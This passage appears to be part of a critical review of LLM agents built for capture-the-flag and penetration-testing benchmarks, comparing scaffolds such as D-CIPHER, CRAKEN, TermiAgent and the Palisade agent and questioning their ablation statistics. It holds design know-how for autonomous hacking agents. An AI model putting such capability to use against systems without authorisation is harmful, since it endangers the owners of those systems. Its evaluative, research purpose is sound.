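A task tree organises one agent's notes, whereas a planner-executor system divides the work between separate model conversations. In one conversation, a model keeps the overall plan and assigns tasks, which models in the other conversations carry out and report back on.

*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for CTF tasks with three kinds of agent. An "auto-prompter" explores the challenge for up to five rounds and writes an opening prompt for the planner. The planner has 30 rounds to explore, delegate and revise its plan. Each delegated task goes to a new executor with an empty history and up to 100 rounds. The executor sees only its last five actions and their results, along with its own earlier reasoning, and ends by writing a summary for the planner. Only the planner may submit a flag or give up. It has no tool for creating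 files or decompiling programs, which discourages it from doing everything itself.

This arrangement keeps the details of each task from crowding out the plan, and it can also save tokens. The single 100-turn loop in the earlier example read about 5 million tokens. Five executors with 20 turns each would read about 1.05 million in total, and the planner would read little beyond its own plans and the executors' summaries. The saving disappears if a summary leaves something out and the next executor has to find it again.

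Udeshi and colleagues ran D-CIPHER on the 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench with a combined limit of $3 per task for all agents. They also reran the benchmark's original baseline, a single ReAct loop with some security tools, and tested D-CIPHER without its planner and without its auto-prompter. Without the planner, a single executor works from the auto-prompter's text.

| Configuration | Tasks solved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tasks solved with GPT-4o |
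|---|---|---|
| Baseline loop | 26 | 12 |
| Auto-prompter and one executor | 28 | 18 |
| Auto-prompter, planner and executors | 38 | 21 |
| Planner and executors only | 44 | 19 |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding the planner increases the number of solved tasks by ten. The gain appears in every category except web security, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one kind of puzzle. Its statistical significance depends on how many tasks both systems solved, which is unpublished. If the full system solved 20 tasks that the single executor missed, and missed 10 that the executor solved, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

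With GPT-4o, the planner adds only three solved tasks. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, from 1.0 to 0.95 also changed the total by three. Udeshi and colleagues suggest that higher temperature helps with creative problem-solving, but such a small change in temperature could easily have no effect, and the three-task difference could be chance. The planner's gain with GPT-4o could be chance too, since it is no larger.

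The auto-prompter seems to have hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this benchmark. Removing it raised the score by six tasks, and nearly all of the gain came from one category, exploiting flaws in compiled programs. On Cybench, the same change lowered the score by one task out of 40. Udeshi and colleagues conclude that the auto-prompter helps in most cases and point to lower costs with it, but differences of one or two tasks are weak evidence that it helps.

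Udeshi and colleagues also compare D-CIPHER with EnIGMA, a single agent with interactive debugging tools and a summariser. On 50 tasks from the training platform Hack The Box, D-CIPHER solved 22, the plain baseline 19 and EnIGMA 13. They took EnIGMA's totals from the EnIGMA paper but reran the baseline to pick up recent model updates, so EnIGMA may have scored lower simply because it used an older release of the model.

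With the planner, the average cost of a solved task rose from $0.36 to $0.52 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from $0.11 to $0.22 for GPT-4o. Some of that increase may come from harder tasks that only the full system solved. Planning also did not make up for weak execution. When Udeshi and colleagues kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the planner but used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for the executors, the number of solved tasks fell from 38 to 26, the same as the baseline loop with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

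### Memory and phases

Some "memory" systems only shorten the running history. PACEagent, from *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses a second model to compact its context. It also has a phase manager, which moves it through reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation so that it learns about its target before attacking. A router connects it to local and external tools.

Liu and colleagues compared PACEagent with the CAI framework, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both. Each agent had five attempts at every challenge, with a limit of 80 steps on the simplest challenges and 150 on the rest. PACEagent's overall score was 65.2% higher, and it used 28% more tokens. They attribute the higher score to PACEagent's three phases and tool connections.

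The comparison cannot support such a specific conclusion, because CAI is itself a large framework and PACEagent differs from it in phases, tools, memory and prompts all at once. The main results don't include a plain loop or a version of PACEagent with a part removed. The gap is also small in absolute terms, since a lead of 0.18 on the simplest challenges is about three of 17 targets.

The exact size of the overall lead over CAI is also uncertain. Applying the benchmark's weights to the reported category leads gives an overall difference of about 0.11, but an overall score of 0.241 that is 65.2% higher than CAI's implies a difference of about 0.095. Rounding does not explain the discrepancy.

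TermiAgent, from Mai and colleagues, has a memory component in the stricter sense. It stores findings in a tree that branches from hosts to services to possible ways in. When the agent works on one service, the software retrieves only the records on the path from that service to the root, which keeps findings about other services out of the prompt.

The system keeps each record in three versions, from most to least detailed: the cleaned-up command output, a list of commands and their outcomes, and a summary of only how far the test has progressed. A "reasoner" reads the summary and sets the next goal, while an "assistant" gets more detail and writes the commands. Compressing each result takes extra work but shortens every later prompt.

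To test the memory, Mai and colleagues built their own benchmark of hosts that each run one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. Success means gaining a command line on the host at least once in five attempts. With Qwen3-30B, a small open model, TermiAgent succeeded on 118 of 230 hosts. Without selective retrieval, it failed on 79 of those 118, and the drop was largest on the hosts with the most services.

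That is a large effect, but the reduced version kept the rest of TermiAgent and pasted the entire memory tree into every prompt, so it was not a plain loop. The experiment shows that a small model does badly when the prompt is full of irrelevant findings, but not that a stronger model with a running history or a simple summary would do equally badly.

Another component did a good share of the work. TermiAgent comes with 1,378 ready-packaged public exploits and instructions for using them, and taking these away lowered the total from 118 to 83. With the full system, the tiny Qwen3-4B took 137 hosts and GPT-5 only 91. Refusals do not explain GPT-5's low score, since it refused just 11 times in 1,150 tests. The score seems to reflect how well a model follows TermiAgent's routine more than how well it can hack. (Mai and colleagues write that TermiAgent succeeded on over half of the hosts with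 every model in the main comparison, but 91 of 230 is 40%.)

They never ran a plain agent on these hosts, but they did run one on the 33 CTF-style tasks of Auto-Pen-Bench, which has a simple built-in agent with basic tools and a single prompt format. The results depend heavily on the model. With Qwen3-30B, TermiAgent solved 15 tasks and the simple agent solved 3. With DeepSeek-V3, TermiAgent solved 15 and the simple agent 10. With GPT-5, TermiAgent solved 11 and the simple agent 22.

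Mai and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had seen the benchmark in training, because the benchmark's developers released official solutions that used the built-in agent. This may well be true, but TermiAgent used the same model, so any memorised solutions must have helped only in the format in which GPT-5 had seen them. Another explanation is that a scaffold designed around a small model's limits hinders a strong one. For instance, TermiAgent solved none of the four cryptography tasks with any model, while the simple agent with GPT-5 solved all four. The two explanations could both be true, and a test on tasks published after GPT-5's training would help to distinguish them.

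### Retrieving outside knowledge

A memory store holds information the agent found during the run, while retrieval can add information missing from both the run and the model's training data, such as a weakness that became public after training ended.

*CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, 2025) added retrieval to D-CIPHER. When the planner delegates a task, the software turns it into a query and searches 1,298 write-ups of how people solved past CTF challenges. A model judges whether the documents are relevant, writes a hint from them, and checks that the hint agrees with the documents and answers the query. If a check fails, the software searches again with a new query or rewrites the hint. The executor receives only the finished hint, which keeps whole documents out of its context.

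Only 43.8% of the retrieved documents passed the relevance check, and 72.7% of the hints failed the check against their sources. Each failure requires further model calls. Since a language model performs these checks, the rates also depend on how accurately it judges.

Shao and colleagues ran CRAKEN and D-CIPHER on NYU CTF Bench with the same five models and the same $3 limit, and removed every write-up from the competition that supplied the benchmark. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved four more of the 200 tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each solved two more. GPT-4.1 solved four fewer, and DeepSeek V3 solved two fewer. Over all five models, the net gain was two tasks in 1,000. The average cost of a solved task rose from $0.52 to $0.68 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from $0.22 to $0.58 with GPT-4o.

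They then tried other forms of retrieval with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 38 tasks without any. A search that follows links between related concepts raised the total to 44. Four other variants lowered it:

- giving the knowledge to the planner instead of the executors: 34
- searching general code examples: 35
- searching exploit scripts: 32
- searching all the collections together: 31

Shao and colleagues infer that write-ups are the most useful material and that knowledge helps more during execution than during planning. Both ideas are plausible, and a hint about the wrong technique can mislead an agent. But the published scores appear to come from one run of each variant, and the best of six variants would probably show some improvement even if retrieval had no effect on average.

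CRAKEN's claim to beat earlier work by three percentage points is also doubtful. The paper compares CRAKEN's 22% (44 tasks) with 19% for D-CIPHER, but Udeshi and colleagues had already reported 22% for D-CIPHER without its auto-prompter, in a paper that shares several authors with CRAKEN.

### Separate roles and validation

In some multi-agent systems, one agent checks another's claims. MAPTA, a web-testing system that Isaac David and Arthur Gervais published in 2025, divides roles among its agents and includes a validation step. Deng and colleagues include it in their survey but not in their experiments.

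Validation addresses a problem that planning and memory do not: a model may report a successful attack that never took place. A second agent can repeat the attack against the live target and check for the claimed effect. Because it does not share the first agent's history, it is less likely to inherit its mistakes. The compute required grows with the number of claims rather than the number of turns, so validation takes little if the first agent makes few claims and a lot if it reports every suspicion.

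A CTF score is a poor measure of this benefit, because checking the flag already shows whether the attack succeeded. If the runner rejects a wrong flag and lets the agent continue, a validator adds little. It may help more under Cybench's rule that one submission ends the attempt, because it can hold back a premature guess. A real security test has no flag, and a false report wastes the time of whoever investigates it. To measure a validator properly, an evaluator would have to count false reports as well as successful attacks, and record how many genuine findings the validator rejects.

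Dividing work between agents with different roles needs a separate test. Deng and colleagues argue that designers split early systems into reconnaissance and exploitation agents because the models of the time followed long instructions badly, and that newer models no longer need the split. Their results partly support this. On the XBOW set, the scores of five older systems ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5, so the gap between the best and worst narrowed from 12 points to 9. But the gap did not keep shrinking with each new model, as four of the same systems were 11 points apart with GPT-5.2's reasoning mode.

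### The baselines the authors chose

Only some of these papers contain the comparison that would isolate the value of a scaffold, namely a plain loop on the same model.

| System | Authors' main comparison | Plain loop on the same model? | Limits in that comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Direct use of language models | No autonomous loop | A person carried out the steps |
| PentestGPT V2 | Four older systems | Yes, as the starting point of the ablation | No common budget |
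| D-CIPHER | EnIGMA and the benchmark's baseline | Yes, with some security tools | $3 per task for D-CIPHER |
| CRAKEN | D-CIPHER | No | $3 per task |
| PACEagent | CAI | No | 80 or 150 steps, five attempts |
| TermiAgent | VulnBot and an automated PentestGPT | Only on 33 CTF-style tasks | Five attempts |

Testing two systems on the same model does not make the comparison fair if the baseline cannot work with that model. VulnBot solved nine Auto-Pen-Bench tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but three with the newer GPT-5. Mai and colleagues read the logs and found that GPT-5 wrote longer, chained commands that VulnBot's software could not handle. A new system that beats VulnBot when both use GPT-5 may therefore be benefiting from a formatting problem that a few lines of code would fix.

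Small repairs can improve a system as much as a new design. Deng and colleagues changed the original PentestGPT only by adding the tool documentation it lacked, and its score on the XBOW set with GPT-4o rose from 27% to 38%, one point short of the best of the five systems they compared. Yet in the main comparison with V2, the older systems ran with their default settings and original tools. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the systems' developers might have got better results, and that V2's lead came from both better tools and better planning.

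New systems, by contrast, are tuned. Deng and colleagues adjusted V2's weights and thresholds on machines outside their test set, and Udeshi and colleagues designed D-CIPHER on 55 separate tasks. Both precautions keep the designers from fitting a scaffold to the test, but neither ensures that the baseline gets the same attention. A plain loop can also improve with a week of work on its prompts and output limits.

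Mai et al. and Liu et al. also built the benchmarks on which their agents did best. The hosts in TermiAgent's benchmark all have publicly known weaknesses, and the agent has a library of packaged public exploits. Designers who know what a test demands can hardly avoid building for it, even if they haven't seen the individual tasks. The 230 hosts in the main test also share 30 weaknesses, with different harmless services around them, so they provide less independent evidence than 230 unrelated hosts would.

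The age of the models tested limits all of this evidence. D-CIPHER showed gains with models released in 2024, and CRAKEN with models from 2024 and early 2025. PACEagent outperformed CAI with a model from early 2025. Only the PentestGPT V2 study compares a large scaffold with a raw shell on a model from late 2025. In that study, the tree and the memory store together account for 17 of the 31 points gained on the XBOW set, and the tool layer, which does no planning, accounts for the other 14.

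## Experiments that change one component at a time

An ablation removes or changes one component of an agent and keeps the rest fixed. Examples include the tests that built PentestGPT V2 up from a raw shell and those that removed D-CIPHER's planner, both run by teams presenting large scaffolds. Ablations of smaller agents show how much a plan, a tool or a cleaner command format adds when the model has little other scaffolding.

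### How scores on InterCode-CTF rose

Scores on the high-school tasks of InterCode-CTF varied widely in the benchmark's first year or so. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in tests by the benchmark's developers. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. That September, EnIGMA's developers reported 72 of 100 and credited the interactive tools they had built for the model. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 of 85 without any interactive tools. The paper came from Palisade Research, which tests the hacking abilities of AI systems.

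These scores come from different sets of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 of the 100 because twelve needed internet resources that no longer existed, two required the model to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. They write that DeepMind dropped the same 15 and seven more, though that would leave 78 tasks, not 81. EnIGMA solved between 57 and 72 of the remaining 85 tasks, depending on how many of the dropped ones it had solved. The Palisade agent, which had five attempts at each task, therefore solved between 9 and 24 more than EnIGMA. The Palisade agent's perfect score in binary exploitation (attacking flaws in compiled programs) comes from the single task left in that category.

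Turtayev and colleagues started from InterCode's "Try Again" loop. The model had ten actions per task and saw only its last five commands and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters. With one attempt per task, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks, GPT-4o solved 26 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 49. With ten attempts, GPT-4 solved 53 and GPT-4o solved 43.

The researchers then read the logs and fixed the problems they found. They showed the agent its whole history, with up to 3,500 characters of each result. They gave it 12 turns because it had often found a flag but run out of turns before submitting it. They also installed the programs that the model had tried to use and switched on "Structured Output", an OpenAI feature that makes the model reply in a fixed data format. None of these fixes involves planning or knowledge of a particular attack.

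The next experiments varied how the turns were organised. In "Plan&Solve", the model listed the files, wrote a plan, followed it, and planned again before the sixth turn. ReAct, in which the model wrote a thought before each action, did better, solving 83% of the tasks with GPT-4o and ten turns. The final version, "ReAct&Plan", used GPT-4o for thoughts and actions, allowed 30 turns, and had o1-preview write one plan before turn 12. This is the agent that solved 81 tasks in five attempts.

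The last step added a plan and a second model and tripled the number of turns, so it is unclear how much planning contributed to the rise from 83% to 95%.

### What each part of the Palisade agent added

Turtayev and colleagues changed one setting of the final agent at a time. The last column below gives the lowest possible exact McNemar p-value, which assumes that the changed agent lost tasks and gained none.

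| Change to the full agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Loss | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – | – |
| o1-preview's plan replaced with GPT-4o's | 79 | 2 | 0.50 |
| No plan | 78 | 3 | 0.25 |
| No extra packages | 78 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 | 0.13 |
| InterCode's command parsing instead of structured output | 73 | 8 | 0.008 |
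| GPT-4o-mini for thoughts and actions | 71 | 10 | 0.002 |

The agent solved three more tasks when o1-preview wrote a plan for it. When GPT-4o wrote both the plan and the actions, the gain was only one task, so two of the three may have come from o1-preview's greater ability and not from planning itself. Turtayev and colleagues name three tasks that o1-preview's plan helped to solve, which suggests that few other results changed. Even so, three tasks are too few to rule out chance.

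Structured output made more difference than the plan. Without it, the agent used InterCode's own method of finding a command in the model's text and solved eight fewer tasks. The full agent had failed only four tasks, so a changed version could have gained at most four. The p-value for structured output is therefore between 0.008 and 0.08, depending on how many tasks were gained and lost. The same reasoning gives a range of 0.002 to 0.03 for the smaller model, which is the only change in the table whose p-value stays below 0.05 throughout its range.

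The agent often solved a task in one or two turns, long before o1-preview would have written a plan. The experiment therefore measures how much a plan helps a run that is already stuck, and gives little evidence about planning at the start. The row for 10 turns is hard to interpret. If the plan still came just before turn 12, an agent with 10 turns never received it, so this change removed the plan along with the extra turns. That agent solved only one task fewer than the version with 30 turns and no plan.

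The repairs to the basic loop look much more important than any of this. GPT-4o solved 43 tasks with ten attempts in the original loop, and 78 with only five attempts and no plan in the improved loop. The repairs, the written thoughts and the extra turns together produced this gain of 35 tasks. Even GPT-4o-mini, with plans from o1-preview, solved 28 more tasks in the improved loop than GPT-4o had in the original loop.

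The ablation accounts for only part of those 35 tasks. With one component removed at a time, the agent solved three fewer tasks without the extra packages, four fewer without the extra turns and eight fewer without structured output, which adds up to 15. Turtayev and colleagues did not test the longer history, the higher output limit or the written thoughts in this way. Five attempts per task would also hide some losses, because an agent that solves a task less reliably may still solve it once in five.

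The result supports their main claim that earlier studies had not got the models to perform as well as they could. It is weaker evidence of how well the agent would do on new tasks. They improved the loop by studying failures on the same benchmark they used for the final score, whereas D-CIPHER and PentestGPT V2 were tuned on separate tasks. The description "plain" is also generous, because the agent gets its plan from a second, stronger model. The version without a plan is closer to a minimal agent, so its score of 78 out of 85 is more useful as a baseline.

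### Tree search and memorised flags

Turtayev and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of action and keeps the most promising. At each step, their agent proposed five candidate actions. For each one, the software reset the environment, repeated all the earlier commands and ran the candidate. An evaluator model picked the best two results, and the search continued from those.

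Tree search takes a lot of computing because it repeats the earlier commands for each candidate it tests. Testing five candidates for the tenth command means running the nine earlier commands five times, or 45 repeated commands for five new ones. The search did better than the original InterCode loop, no better than ReAct&Plan, and worse than repeated ReAct attempts. Turtayev and colleagues think the tasks were too straightforward for a tree to help. The benchmark also had only four tasks left to solve, so it could hardly have shown a benefit. Tree search may have had more opportunity to help on the longer attacks in the tests of PentestGPT V2.

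The high scores could also have meant that the models had seen the tasks in training. An earlier agent based on GPT-3.5-Turbo, when stuck, had sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. To check, Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving anything and gave it 12 turns per task. It got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which they interpreted as a sign that the flags were easy to guess, and the other two took longer.

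The check was inconclusive. In one normal run, the agent attacked a web address that belonged to a different task and returned that task's flag. Turtayev and colleagues conclude that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but they could not confirm it. Asking only for flags would also miss cases where a model had memorized how to solve a task but not its flag.

Memorised tasks would affect the ablation as well as the total. A model that remembers how to solve a task will solve it with or without a plan, so the plan appears to add nothing on that task. Some of the small losses in the table could therefore understate how much the components would help on unfamiliar tasks.

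### Four scaffolds on Cybench

A few months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had compared four versions of one scaffold on Cybench's harder tasks. In the standard version, called "structured bash", each reply contained a reflection on the last result, a plan with its current status, a thought, a log of past actions, and a command. The "action-only" version kept only the command. A third version sent the model's input to a pseudoterminal so the model could work with programs that wait for further input, and the fourth added web search.

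The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which each version found the flag in at least one of three attempts. "Guided" runs included the benchmark's leading questions.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Action-only | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Pseudoterminal | 8 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Web search | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

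The pseudoterminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hindered GPT-4o. In guided runs, Claude used it to solve a task that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours. With the other scaffolds, Claude solved no task that had taken the fastest team longer than 52 minutes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pseudoterminal lets a model do more but also gives it more ways to go wrong. This explanation is reasonable, but the results with structured bash and the pseudoterminal differ by at most four tasks, which is too few to rule out chance.

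With the written fields, the models solved at most three more tasks, and Claude solved no more in guided runs. GPT-4o answered a slightly smaller share of the guiding questions correctly with the fields (40.1%) than without them (44.4%). Retries alone could produce effects of this size. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o with structured bash solved five tasks when given one attempt at each and seven when the best of three attempts counted, a gain as large as the one seen with the written fields.

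The action-only version removed a simple form of memory along with the plan and the thought, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered. The agent saw only its opening prompt and the last three turns, so anything older was lost unless the model copied it into a later reply. The log field gave it a place to do that. A scaffold that keeps the full history, as the Palisade agent's did, would not need the log for this purpose.

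### Five additions to three penetration-testing agents

The studies described so far mostly removed parts from agents. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) instead added parts they thought were missing from three existing agents, all of which used GPT-4 and divided the work among several modules. They used the public release of PentestGPT and rebuilt the other two, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, from published descriptions.

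The tests used 14 practice machines with 204 subtasks in total, between 8 and 22 per machine. The score was the share of subtasks completed. A person could step in when an agent got stuck, so these scores do not measure fully autonomous hacking. On reconnaissance tasks, for example, AutoAttacker needed seven interventions over 25 interactions.

The table gives each agent's starting score and the gain that Huang and colleagues report for each addition, in percentage points.

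| Addition | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Global context memory, which keeps earlier results across phases | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messages that pass results between modules in a fixed form | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Checks that block needless or repeated actions | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning, which reorders goals after a failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
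| Real-time monitoring of the network | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Taken at face value, these are among the largest component effects in the literature on hacking agents. Adaptive planning roughly doubles AutoAttacker's score, and memory helps all three agents. The gains also fit the agents' designs. PenHeal, which already had persistent planning and retrieved guidance, gained least from memory. A single-loop agent doesn't need messages between modules, because its running history already contains every result.

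The numbers are harder to accept, because each agent's starting score and five gains add up to exactly 100%, which is also the maximum score in the table. Huang and colleagues list every addition as a separate version of the agent, so the gains should come from separate tests. Such gains would add up to 100% only if each failed subtask could be solved by exactly one of the five additions. But the additions should overlap, since shared memory and better messages would both stop a scan result from getting lost. The total would be less surprising if the gains came partly from dividing past failures among five causes. As reported, the gains should not be used to rank components.

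Comparing the agents with GPT-4 alone raises another difficulty. Used as an ordinary chat model, GPT-4 scored 72.7%, well above the starting scores of all three agents built on it. Adding adaptive planning raised PenHeal's score only to 72.4%. A reader could conclude that dividing GPT-4 into modules greatly harms its performance and that the additions mostly undo the harm.

But the totals do not seem to have been calculated in the same way. Huang and colleagues also give scores for seven categories of task, and GPT-4's total of 72.7% is exactly the average of its seven scores. PenHeal's seven scores average 73.3%, but its total is given as 52.1%. The average for PentestGPT is 68.6%, against a total of 41.2%, and for AutoAttacker it is 46.3%, against 25.9%. Judged by the averages, PenHeal does about as well as plain GPT-4, and the modules do little harm except in AutoAttacker. The study gives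 no good reason to think that any of the three scaffolds beats the model on its own, but it also doesn't show that they are 20 to 47 points worse.

### Temperature, top-p and reply length

Some settings affect a score without changing the scaffold's structure. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) kept D-CIPHER's multi-agent design fixed and varied temperature, the limit on tokens per reply, and top-p, which restricts the model to the most probable tokens that together make up a given share of the probability. They tested each setting once on each of 50 tasks.

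Shao and colleagues chose the tasks from NYU CTF Bench, using the results of 12 earlier configurations of D-CIPHER and CRAKEN to get a mix of difficulties without too many trivial or hopeless tasks. A set like this is cheaper to run and better at detecting changes, but its percentages are not comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 tasks at the default settings, with a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and a limit of 4,096 tokens. It did worse at every other temperature tested. It solved 32 to 34 tasks with top-p values from 0.25 to 0.85, and shorter or longer token limits lowered the score. Shao and colleagues infer that strong models benefit from more randomness because it helps them explore.

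All three peaks, however, fall on the default configuration, where the result of 38 tasks matches Claude's baseline. If Shao and colleagues reused the baseline run in all three series of tests, one lucky run would be enough to produce all three peaks.

Luck could plausibly explain the difference. When Dhakal and colleagues ran the XBOW agent twice, it solved about a fifth of its tasks in one run but not the other. If D-CIPHER varied as much, the result would change on 10 or 11 of the 50 tasks between two runs with identical settings. With 11 changes, one run would solve at least five more tasks than the other nearly a quarter of the time. Running the default settings several more times would show whether 38 is typical.

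GPT-4.1 was less sensitive to temperature and top-p. It solved 20 tasks at the default settings and at most 21 when one setting was varied, at a temperature of 0.6 in one series and a top-p of 0.9 in the other. These results do not support a general rule that more randomness helps.

Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 8,192 unexpectedly cut GPT-4.1's score from 20 tasks to 10, a drop too large to blame on ordinary variation. Shao and colleagues suggest that long replies distract the model or make it drift. That may be right, but the higher limit only permits longer replies. Longer replies could also have used up a budget sooner or run into another software limit. Counting the tokens the model wrote per reply would help separate these explanations.

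Changing the model made a much larger difference than changing most of these settings. With the same scaffold and defaults, seven models solved between 4 and 38 of the 50 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one agent architecture. A setting that suits D-CIPHER's long exchanges between planner and executors might not suit a short loop.

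### Component effects on NYU CTF Bench

Readers often draw conclusions about a component without an ablation. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares D-CIPHER's 19.0% on NYU CTF Bench with EnIGMA's 13.5% and attributes the whole difference to D-CIPHER's division of context among three agents, but the two systems also differ in prompts, tools and much else.

D-CIPHER's ablation supports only part of this explanation. The planner helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the system solved more tasks without the auto-prompter, which is also one of the three agents.

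Faulty tasks make small effects on this benchmark even harder to interpret. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a system that revises its own scaffold, left out eight of the 200 tasks because they would not start reliably in its sandbox. Every version of an agent fails a task that never starts, but a task that starts only some of the time distorts an ablation, because a failure to start looks the same as a failure of the component under test. None of CRAKEN's forms of retrieval changed the number of tasks solved on the full set by as many as eight.

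### Why component effects do not add up

Even in a careful ablation, the measured effect of a component depends on which other components the agent has. Suppose that a plain loop solves 50 of 100 tasks, that adding either a planner or a memory store raises this to 60, and that adding both raises it to 62. The gains overlap because both components keep an important password in the model's context. Removing the planner from the full agent lowers the score by only two tasks, which makes it look almost useless, even though adding it to the plain loop raises the score by ten.

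Adding components to an agent one at a time, as in the PentestGPT V2 study, has the same problem. In the example above, whichever component was added first would get credit for ten tasks, and the other would get credit for two. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) also builds up its agent this way, from a single executor to a configuration with a reconnaissance node, a planner and an evaluator.

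An evaluator could avoid this by testing every combination, but the number of runs grows quickly. Turtayev and colleagues tested eight configurations on 85 tasks with five attempts each, for as many as 3,400 runs. Their settings allow 96 combinations, which would take up to 40,800 runs. Testing each component twice, once by adding it to the plain loop and once by removing it from the full agent, takes fewer runs. If the two effects agree, the component probably works independently of the others. If they differ, other components duplicate part of its function or depend on it.

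Removing a component can also exaggerate its value, because the designers built the other parts around it. A team that had never had structured output would probably have written a better command parser than the one Turtayev and colleagues fell back on. Their agent lost eight tasks when they removed structured output, but a well-built agent without it might have lost fewer.

Very high and very low scores limit what an ablation can detect. The Palisade agent left four tasks unsolved, so no addition could have gained more than four. *CyberEvolver* reports that the best result in the original NYU CTF Bench paper was 10 of 200 tasks, with GPT-4, so removing a component from that agent could have lowered its score by at most ten tasks.

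More tasks of medium difficulty would help. The plan in the Palisade agent changed the result on about 3.5% of the tasks. At that rate, an evaluator would need roughly 170 tasks to see six results change, which would give a p-value of about 0.03 if all six changed in the same direction. If some changed the other way, the evaluator would need more tasks. Repeating each configuration would also show how much the score varies between identical runs.

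Even with a larger sample, an evaluator would not know whether the result holds for another model. D-CIPHER's planner helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than GPT-4o, and Cybench's pseudoterminal helped one model and hindered the other. The Palisade ablation is good evidence that a late plan helped GPT-4o little on short, high-school tasks. A 2026 model attacking a network of several machines might need a plan much more, or it might already write a better one in its own replies.

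## Different agents run with the same model

An ablation measures what one part contributes to one team's agent. Researchers can also keep the model fixed and swap the whole agent, which tests whether one finished design beats another when each has all the parts its developers built to work together. Because complete agents differ in prompts, tools and history handling all at once, a swap cannot show which difference mattered. If researchers publish results task by task, the comparison also shows whether the agents fail on the same tasks, which an ablation of a single agent cannot reveal.

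Zhang and colleagues varied only parts of one scaffold on Cybench, and Dhakal and colleagues compared the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Pi on the XBOW set. In May 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at the security company Alias Robotics and Klagenfurt University reported results for five quite different scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks.

### Five scaffolds on Cybench

Every scaffold used alias2-mini, a model from Alias Robotics that performs mid-range among current models on these tasks. Each scaffold ran once on each task, with a time limit taken from Cybench's estimate for that task.

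| Scaffold | Design | Tasks solved (of 33) | Cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Coding agent with a free shell and heavy context compaction | 15 | $5,122 | $341 |
| Codex | Coding agent with a free shell and shorter replies | 15 | $1,713 | $114 |
| GCAI | 1,344-line loop tuned for CTF tasks, which restarts after a failure | 10 | $1,279 | $128 |
| Mistral Vibe | Small coding agent with its own format for tool calls | 10 | $970 | $97 |
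| CAI | Security framework with a fixed set of tools | 7 | $727 | $104 |

Codex needed 18.4 hours for the whole set, Mistral Vibe 21.9 and Claude Code 26.8. GCAI and CAI took 46.3 hours between them.

alias2-mini has a flat price of $5 per million tokens, input or output, so the costs are proportional to token counts. Claude Code used about a billion tokens and Codex about a third as many. Claude Code's long replies (roughly 1,390 tokens on average, against 284 for Mistral Vibe) also lengthened its history. On one reverse-engineering task that no scaffold solved, Claude Code used 18.2 million input tokens in 219 turns, while Codex used 5.3 million in 144. A provider that discounts repeated input would probably charge much less for Claude Code's long histories, so the threefold difference in cost applies only to this price list.

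The differences in solved tasks are less certain than they look. Claude Code solved every task that GCAI solved and five more (exact McNemar p = 0.06). It solved nine tasks that CAI missed and missed one that CAI solved (p = 0.02), but this difference would not be significant after correcting for all the possible comparisons. The results are reasonable evidence that CAI did worse than the two large coding agents under these conditions, but they provide little evidence about the order of the others.

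### Which tasks each scaffold solved

An agent's solve set consists of the tasks it solves. The union of several solve sets contains every task that at least one agent solved, and an exclusive solve is a task that only one agent solved. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues analyzed the solve sets of four scaffolds and tested Mistral Vibe separately.

| Solved by | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Codex, GCAI and CAI | 4 |
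| Claude Code, Codex and GCAI | 6 |
| Claude Code, Codex and CAI | 2 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 2 |
| Claude Code only | 1 |
| Codex only | 1 |
| CAI only | 1 |
| None of the four | 16 |

The four scaffolds other than Mistral Vibe solved 17 tasks between them, two more than the strongest solved alone, because Claude Code, Codex and CAI each solved one task that the other three did not. Mistral Vibe solved nine of those 17 tasks and one new one, which brings the total for all five to 18. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that scaffolds fail on different tasks, and that the best harness is therefore a combination of scaffolds.

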